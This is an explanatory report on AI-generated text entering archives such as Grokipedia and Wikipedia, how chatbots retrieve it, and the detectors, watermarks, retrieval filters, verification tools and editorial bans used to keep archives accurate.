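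### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Grok wrote or adapted the articles in Grokipedia, so we know without a detector that this archive contains AI text. In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions and found that the model cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reprints the newspaper's account. The citations appeared mainly on obscure or sensitive topics, according to Rahul M's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (2026).

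When asked about the Iranian telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and linked the company to the office of Iran's supreme leader, a stronger claim than Wikipedia makes. This shows that the choice of encyclopedia can change an answer, though the stronger claim may still be true.

Another answer fits the loop better. In a response about the historian Richard Evans, who was an expert witness in a trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia while repeating details that the *Guardian* had already debunked. An AI-written article had entered an archive, another company's model retrieved it, and the answer was wrong.

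The *Guardian* did not ask the question again with Grokipedia blocked, so ChatGPT might have found the same details on another page or produced them from its training. Grok may also have copied the details from a human writer, in which case AI spread the error but did not create it. The case still matters, because a reader would have received the same wrong answer either way.

Journalists chose these questions, so we can't infer from nine citations how often ChatGPT relies on Grokipedia. Larger counts suggest that it seldom does. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports that Google's AI tools had also begun to cite it, but that it was still a minor source. By October 2026, the marketing software company Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about one for every 70, according to Everything-PR's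 *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Use could still be much heavier on topics that Wikipedia barely covers.

Grokipedia has also begun to go out of date. The blog Techdirt, citing Lawfare, reported in August 2026 that the site had effectively stopped accepting updates in April. Several users' requests to add SpaceX's stock market launch in June were still waiting for review. A chatbot that relies on such a page could repeat statements that have become false since Grok wrote them.

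### How much AI text chatbots retrieve

Individual cases don't show how often chatbots read AI-written pages. Druck and Smith's figures for ChatGPT are among the few direct estimates, and they depend heavily on the questions asked.

Druck and Smith turned popular Google searches into questions and wrote others by hand. Their ChatGPT set had 843 questions comparing named things, such as products or restaurants, and 159 asking for advice. They left out questions for which ChatGPT did not search the web. The table shows the share of cited pages that GPTZero labelled as wholly or partly AI-written.

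| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

Most of the questions were comparisons, so the overall figures are close to those for comparisons. If both types of question counted equally, the shares would be about 31% and 37%. The study gives no figure for factual questions, which matter most for accuracy.

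The published margin of error, about one percentage point either way, covers only chance differences in which pages were sampled, not the detector's mistakes. If GPTZero wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages and caught all the AI text, the true share in June would be about 40%. If it also missed some AI text, the true share would be higher than that. But a constant rate of false alarms can't explain why the figure rose between January and June.

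The rise could come from a change in ChatGPT's search as well as from more AI text on the web. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. A shift like that could quickly raise or lower the share of AI-written references. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" how it indexes and ranks pages (*AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*).

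*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while sites that explain such material second-hand fell. The primary sources are probably more accurate than the pages they overtook. However, the most-cited sites are Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider, according to *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025). Anyone can post AI text on Reddit or Wikipedia, so a list of sites is a poor guide to who wrote the cited pages.

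Southern also reports that most answers to logged-out free users involved no search. These answers can contain errors learned in training, but not errors from newly retrieved pages. Druck and Smith used logged-in accounts and kept only questions that led to a search, so their 42.7% figure doesn't describe the typical ChatGPT answer.

Allaham and Diakopoulos's independent estimate of about 16% is probably a better guide to factual questions, because they asked about subjects such as politics and health. They used a different detector and did not measure change over time, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the rise that Druck and Smith found. Neither team checked how many of the AI-written pages were wrong.

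### Have models become less accurate?

Limited evidence suggests that leading models' accuracy is steady or improving. If AI text were already doing widespread damage, we would expect these models to get more facts wrong than they did in 2023. The best models invented package names about as often in Churilov's 2026 test as in 2024, and Wiki Education's Sage Ross thinks that current models can produce accurate facts. This evidence covers only package names and one expert's impression.

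Search makes it harder to compare the accuracy of early chatbots with that of later ones. Early consumer chatbots answered mainly from their training and were often out of date, as Axios points out. They had almost no chance of correctly answering a question about last week's election. A chatbot with search can find the result, even if many of the other pages it finds are AI-written. So for recent events, the benefit of search is probably much greater than any harm from AI text so far.

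In Huang and colleagues' test, retrieved passages made DeepSeek-V3 less accurate even when humans had written all of them. If a chatbot becomes less accurate when it uses search, the cause could therefore be a weak retriever rather than AI-generated text.

Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also reports tests on news, in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked eight search tools questions about news articles. The Tow Center ran a single round of tests, so the results can't show whether the tools were getting better or worse. The tests also measured how well the tools found and credited articles, not whether the articles themselves contained errors.

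### Why a rising average can hide harm

Suppose better training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it would have reached 83% if the archive had contained no AI errors. Comparing the old and new scores shows the gain of 20 points but not the three points lost to those errors. A rise in accuracy therefore rules out only damage large enough to outweigh all the improvements made over the same period.

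Errors in small groups of questions are even easier to overlook. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 questions on a test are about places where people speak a language with few speakers. If a model used to answer 20 of these correctly and its successor answers only 10, the overall score falls by a quarter of a percentage point. The standard error on that test is about 0.6 points for a model that is right 80% of the time, so nobody would notice the drop unless the testers reported those 40 questions separately.

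Tests are least likely to include the questions that most need checking. Test writers need answers they can confirm, so they favour well-documented facts. A fixed test can't cover anything that happened after it was written. A test in English won't detect that a model has learned bad Greenlandic from badly translated articles. Bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist, would not have affected results on any ordinary medical test, because no examiner would ask about it.

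### Why it is hard to isolate the archive's effect

None of these measurements isolates the effect of AI text in archives on deployed models. Since 2023, developers have changed their models' size, training, data filtering and search methods, while the archives have also changed. If accuracy on some topic fell, any of these changes could be the cause.

For training, the cleanest experiment would compare two identical models, one trained on an archive as it is and the other on the same archive without AI errors. Training a leading model twice would be very expensive. Also, no version of the web free of AI text covers events after 2022, and filtering with a detector would remove some human text and miss some AI text. Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison of training mixtures on smaller models, but used synthetic text they had generated themselves.

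To test the effect on search, a company could answer each question twice, once with its usual pages and once with AI-written pages blocked. This is much cheaper, but blocking pages also removes any correct information they contain. In Chen's experiment, filtering out AI text made answers less accurate. A fair test would have to replace each blocked page with a human-written page on the same point, which may not exist for obscure questions. Outside researchers would also struggle to run this test on ChatGPT, because they don't control which pages it can search.

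Planting a made-up term, as Osmanovic Thunström did, avoids most of these problems, because the term can have only one origin. Researchers could test the full loop by planting errors that a model had produced by itself and checking whether other models repeated them. But each test would cover only one claim, and the *Cureus* paper shows that a planted claim can end up in the medical literature.

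## What keeps an archive accurate as AI text enters it?

The people who run an archive can refuse AI text, label it, rank it lower in search, or check every contribution for mistakes, whoever wrote it. Checking works best where a computer can do most of it, as with code. On Wikipedia, someone usually has to open a source and read it to check a claim, and editors have decided that banning chatbot text takes less work. To enforce the ban, editors still have to identify AI text, and even with a good detector they have to review what it flags.

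### Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete some AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that they did so because people could generate bogus articles faster than editors could remove them. According to Slashdot's summary of that report, the signs that justify deletion include phrases meant for a chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations of papers that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough, according to 林. The rule therefore catches articles that nobody read before posting, but people can get around it by deleting the stock phrase and including plausible references.

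Editors then restricted AI writing more broadly. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but people could still add AI text to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 a wider rule replaced it, under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited" (quoted in 404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. The other exception is for translation (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

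*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the new rule and most supported it. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and do far more damage than a person using a chatbot. Other language editions set their own rules. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026 and requires anyone who translates with AI to know both languages.

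Wikipedia's companion guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, covers people who have already added a lot of AI text. Editors must first establish that a user has a history of posting it. If that user is blocked or inactive, editors can undo edits that fit the same pattern without reviewing each one. They can also propose deleting any article that has no other significant author, and an administrator may delete it after five days if nobody objects. Anyone can restore the text, but only after checking all of it against its sources.

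This moves the work of checking from the people who remove text to the people who want to keep it. Some correct text will be lost, but probably not much, because few cited sentences passed the check in Wiki Education's audit.

### Is the ban working?

The best enforcement figures come from Wiki Education's courses. In the second half of 2025, its software raised 1,406 alerts about AI text, but only 314 concerned live articles. Wiki Education reports that 217 of the 6,357 new editors it supported that autumn set off more than one alert. Most editors who were warned seem to have stopped after one warning. Newcomers to Wikipedia outside these courses have no instructor or staff member reading their work, so fewer of them may stop.

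Editors also disagree about individual cases. Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting several articles whose content a chatbot had made up, and other editors removed the deletion notices.

Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has automatically warned people who paste text that still carries a chatbot's hidden formatting data. This should reach well-meaning beginners who don't know the rule, but it won't stop someone who removes the formatting first, and some people have a reason to do that. Sage Ross of Wiki Education says promoters once had to work hard to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone, and a chatbot now does it for them. According to Wiki Education, even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly.

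Translators at OKA, the organisation whose AI-assisted articles contained false details, may still use AI. But a translator who gets four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification loses the right to edit, 404 Media reports. Editors can apply this rule without knowing which tool a translator used, because it depends only on the errors.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defends keeping AI from editing articles directly. He told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent fewer things but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). That assessment is hard to reconcile with how capable the leading models have become, unless he means the narrower task of matching claims to sources. Ross thinks current models can get the facts right and still fail at this task.

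### Journals, arXiv and Stack Overflow

Journals mostly allow AI but ask authors to declare it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked for this since 2023. It also holds authors responsible for everything in the paper and doesn't let them list a chatbot as a co-author.

Very few authors declare that they used AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) found a declaration in 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%. AI use also grew about as fast at journals with an AI policy as at journals without one. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in about half of full biomedical papers from 2024, so readers can infer almost nothing about whether a paper used AI from a missing declaration.

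The preprint server arXiv also asks authors to report significant use of AI. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. Moderators were getting hundreds of reviews a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. Moderators can apply this rule without guessing whether AI wrote a paper. But it delays good reviews as well as bad ones, and it doesn't address invented references in ordinary research papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most of those references get past arXiv's moderators.

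Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Too many of the answers were wrong, and people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. In mid-2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors because it believed they were suspending innocent people as a result. Many moderators went on strike, partly because they thought they could no longer enforce the ban. Both concerns were reasonable, as some arithmetic about detectors shows.

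### Why a good detector still accuses many people

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of LLMs could tell whether AI had written an article about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, nine in ten of their accusations would be right only if about half of the articles they looked at were AI-written.

Suppose an expert reads 1,000 new articles, 50 of them AI-written, and is right 90% of the time about both kinds. The expert will catch 45 of the AI articles but will also wrongly accuse the authors of 95 of the 950 human ones. About two-thirds of the accusations are then false. (In practice people probably speak up only when they feel sure, which should make them right more often.)

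Detectors do much better than that, but even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when an archive has many human-written pages. English Wikipedia had about 6.9 million articles at the start of 2025. If 99% of those are human-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human text, scanning them all would flag about 68,000 human articles. Half of Wiki Education's staff needed a month to check 178 articles. At that pace, the same staff would need more than 30 years to check just the false alarms.

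Pangram raised no false alarms on old student edits, so its false-alarm rate is probably far below 1%, though not necessarily zero. A detector that flags none of 3,000 human texts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a full scan would produce roughly 6,800 false alarms, or about three years of work.

The simplest approach is to run an AI detector only on text added since ChatGPT's release. Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline treats anything older as very unlikely to be AI-written, and editors could use each article's history to find the newer sentences.

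Missed AI text is harder to measure than false alarms. 林 notes that detectors can be misled by rewording, unusual layout and text from models they weren't trained on. Detectors also don't check whether a sentence is true. Wiki Education uses Pangram only to decide which text people should read closely, because flagged text is much more likely to contain claims that don't match their sources.

### Watermarks, records of origin and old copies

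A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to its output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can repeat the splits and count the green tokens to detect the watermark.

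If the two parts are equal in size, a human text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones by chance. The number of standard deviations above that is

z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A 200-token passage with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million human passages would score that high by chance. This is a much stronger signal than the output of a detector that judges text by its style.

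Editing quickly weakens the watermark. If someone rewords the passage so that half of its tokens no longer follow the pattern, only about half of those will be green, which leaves about 120 green tokens in total and a z of 2.8. Roughly one human passage in 350 would score as high, so in a large archive such a score would be very weak evidence that a passage is AI-generated.

Watermarks also depend on the developer to include them. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computer can leave the watermark out. So a watermark can show that a text came from a particular model, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote it. Yu and colleagues add that marking individual documents doesn't address what happens when AI documents make up most of the search results.

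Provenance, the record of where a text came from and which sources it relies on, would help accuracy more than knowing whether an AI wrote it. If the BBC article about the Casio watch had cited Wikipedia for the date, editors could have seen at once that the article was not independent evidence for it. Wikipedia records who added each sentence and when, but it records where that person found the fact only if they cited their source honestly. Other web publishers usually record even less.

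Archive copies made before ChatGPT's release are the only large body of text whose human origin hardly anyone disputes. Researchers can use them to measure how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag human writing, and developers can use them to limit errors in training. However, the copies contain nothing written after 2022, and some contain many errors, including the wrong release year for the Casio watch.

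### Filters at the point of search

An archive's editors can't control what the rest of the web publishes, so a search system needs its own protection. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which AI answers were used as sources for later answers. Filtering out AI text with a detector made answers less accurate, but filtering out near-duplicates did not.

The detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but five different models generated the texts in this experiment. It was best at removing text from GPT-3.5, Qwen and ChatGLM3. Text from the other two models got through more often, so some of what the filter passed to the models as human writing was AI text whose style was less like the detector's training data.

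The near-duplicate filter measured how many three-word sequences the five retrieved documents shared. If the overlap passed a set limit, the filter dropped the document that contributed most to it, replaced it with the next one in the ranking and measured again. With the filter, the retrieved documents generally contained the right answer more often, which fits the earlier arithmetic on copies.

With either filter, the share of human text still fell in every round, but more slowly. The near-duplicate filter also misses articles that make the same claim in different words, and today's models can reword text very easily. A filter that compares claims instead of phrases would be worth testing.

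The choice of retriever also affects how many false documents reach the top results. When Chen and colleagues planted five false documents for each question, these made up 18% to 47% of the top five results with the keyword method BM25 and 49% to 74% with three dense retrievers. In Yu's experiment with deliberately false articles, however, BM25 performed poorly, while an LLM-based ranker kept nearly all of them out.

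These results are compatible. An LLM ranker processes the question and the document together, unlike a dense retriever. Yu's team made its false articles by writing an engaging draft and then replacing names and figures with wrong ones. A model that has learned the answer to a common question can detect such a change, but it would be much less likely to detect a wrong release date for an obscure watch. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that LLM ranking is often too expensive for a large search engine.

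The model that wrote the answers was a second safeguard. Even when BM25 retrieved false articles, they made up at most 0.5% of the model's citations. Here too, the questions covered topics that a model has probably learned something about in training.

Yu and colleagues also propose several safeguards that they did not test:

- A filter could hold back pages that read very fluently but cite little. This might work against content farms. It would miss the Wikipedia articles in Wiki Education's audit, which had plenty of citations, and could catch good human writers who don't use footnotes.
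- A "provenance graph" would map which pages took their claims from which others. A search system could then count ten copies of one claim as a single source. Building the map is the hard part, because pages seldom admit what they copied.
- Search companies could track which AI agents repeatedly publish false text and block them. Wikipedia's editors already do something similar by hand when they undo a user's whole series of edits.

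Weighting pages by their source is common, but its effect on AI errors is unclear. Next's list of largely AI-generated news sites would let a search engine or a Wikipedia tool warn about all of them at once. The Wikipedia references that LaLIST reports average about 14 per cited site, so one decision about a site could apply to many references. However, a careful article on a listed site would get the same warning as the rest.

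A chatbot could also trace each claim to a primary source before repeating it. For the watch, that would have meant reading Casio's product page instead of the BBC's article. The experiments on feedback loops have not tested this, and it would fail wherever the primary source is a printed book or behind a paywall.

### Checks that ignore who wrote the text

A code test checks whether a program gives the right result, whoever or whatever wrote it. Where good tests exist, they screen code much better than a ban on AI-generated code does. But a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. A function that takes eight bytes of data has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

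Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. A programmer writes down a property exactly, such as "for any input, the program never reads outside its own memory". Someone then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. If any step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

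Until recently, formal verification took too much expert labour for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases a bug made the property false, so Claude found and patched the bug before proving the property. An archive that accepted those patches and proofs would become more reliable through AI contributions, and its users could check the proofs by machine instead of trusting Claude.

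People still have to trust the statement of what Claude proved. For one library for RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs or multithreaded programs, or show that the library calculates the right answers. A careless reader could take "verified" to mean far more than that. So people have to read the statement of what was proved instead of the code, which is usually much less to read but takes more expertise.

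When someone changes the code, the proof checker can also run again and report that the old proof no longer works, whereas an old human review stays in the archive with no warning that it may be out of date.

Most statements in an encyclopedia, such as "Kalai was born in autumn", can't be proved formally. The closest substitute is checking the citation. Software can look up whether the cited work exists, although nine in ten of the papers it flagged in Sakai's audit were false alarms. Checking the citation also means deciding whether the work supports the claim, which requires reading it.

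### Why citation checks work better on suspicious text

In an interview summarised by 林, Lebleu said that one Wikipedia volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their cited sources, but that it still makes mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on the text. Suppose such a tool catches 90% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones.

| 100 cited sentences from | Unsupported | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
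|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles | 80 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Careful human articles | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |

(The numbers are invented, though the first row is consistent with Wiki Education's audit.) The same tool is excellent on one kind of text but a nuisance on the other. A detector can therefore be useful even if nobody uses it to delete anything, since it can direct the citation checker to articles where the checker's flags will mostly be right.

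Wiki Education's procedure follows this principle, with people doing the second step. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph that supports it. Wiki Education says the text may go back if the author can do this, whether a person or AI wrote it. Many students swore that they had written the text themselves, and the check made it unnecessary to settle whether they had. Of the teachers who had received alerts and answered a survey, 87% found the alerts somewhat or very useful.

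### AI as a repair tool

Language models that add errors to an archive can also help find errors already there. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE with human checks on a random sample and estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with another fact there. Experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used CLAIRE.

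CLAIRE can't keep an archive accurate on its own. Given one statement with a real conflict and one without, the best fully automatic system tested would rate the conflicting one as more suspicious only about 75% of the time. CLAIRE also finds only conflicts within Wikipedia, so it would miss a wrong date that every article repeats.

An earlier system, SIDE, looked for citations that don't support their claims and suggested better ones from the web. *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2023) reported that, for the 10% of citations SIDE rated least likely to support their claims, people preferred its suggestion to the original 70% of the time. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that Wikipedia's own users chose SIDE's suggestion about twice as often as the existing citation, but chose neither twice as often as they chose SIDE's. So SIDE was good at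 finding weak citations but less good at replacing them.

AI can also write better articles than the ones an archive has, at least in some fields. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski et al., 2024), experts checked statements from gene articles written by the AI system WikiCrow and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing which source each statement came from. 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's.

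This looks like the opposite of what Wiki Education found, probably because the text was produced differently. WikiCrow searches for papers and writes from their contents. Someone who asks a chatbot for an encyclopedia article may get text generated largely from its training, with references that merely fit the topic. Wikipedia's gene articles are also fairly easy to beat, because many are short and few people maintain them. It would be much more surprising if an AI system did as well against a Featured Article.

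Students in seven Wiki Education courses filled in an anonymous form when they had used an AI tool, and in 87% of the 102 responses they called it helpful. They used it to spot gaps in articles, find sources and check drafts against the assignment's requirements. English Wikipedia's ban allows all of these uses. None of the students reported having AI write the text, though any who had might not have admitted it.

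### When to ban and when to check

A ban on AI text and a rule that admits whatever passes a check have the same aim, and the better choice depends largely on what checking costs. If reviewers have to examine several AI drafts to get one good one, the real cost is

time per usable item = checking time per item / share that pass

Some invented figures show how the balance can change.

| | Checking time | Share that pass | Time per usable item | Time to write one by hand |
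|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article drafted by a chatbot | 3 hours | 1/3 | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| The same, with more reliable drafts | 3 hours | 3/4 | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| The same, with software that finds the supporting passages | 1 hour | 1/3 | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Small code change with good tests | 20 minutes | 1/2 | 40 minutes | 4 hours |

The top row is roughly Wikipedia's situation as described by Wiki Education, whose staff say they would spend far longer verifying an AI-written article than researching and writing one themselves. While that is true, a ban is sensible even though it excludes some good text. The next two rows suggest this may change. If models learn to write from sources as WikiCrow does, or if citation checkers improve, Wikipedia would lose more by refusing AI drafts than by reviewing them.

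The formula doesn't account for who does the work. A contributor who saves a day by using AI may leave a stranger with 40 minutes of review, and a project can run out of reviewers long before it runs out of contributors. Apache DataFusion addresses this without banning AI by limiting open pull requests, and Wiki Education does so by requiring the contributor to find the supporting paragraph.

Checks also let some errors through, and more of them as the number of drafts grows. Suppose a third of drafts are good and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the bad ones. Then 100 drafts will yield about 33 good articles and three bad ones, and 10,000 drafts will yield more than 300 bad ones. Such a check still does much better than the gate in Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, which lets in AI text whether it is right or wrong.

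There is a strong case for checking AI-generated code and formal proofs rather than banning them. A ban would be hard to enforce because merged AI code looks about as good as human code, and it would also deprive programmers of a lot of useful work. Maintainers need to spend their limited time on what the tests leave out, such as security holes and outdated manuals.

Neither policy suits research papers well. A ban is unrealistic now that most biomedical papers show signs of LLM use, and much of that use only improves the English. Checking a finding properly can mean repeating the study. But journals can make quick checks routine, by looking up every reference and asking authors who search a public dataset for statistical links how many they tested. Asking about the number of links tested would do more for accuracy, since false links can mislead doctors.

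Small-language Wikipedias may have only one or two people to apply any policy. Developers can protect their models by cleaning the text before training, and *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* reports that this helped most for the lower-quality editions. But the bad articles stay in place for readers and for any chatbot that retrieves them.
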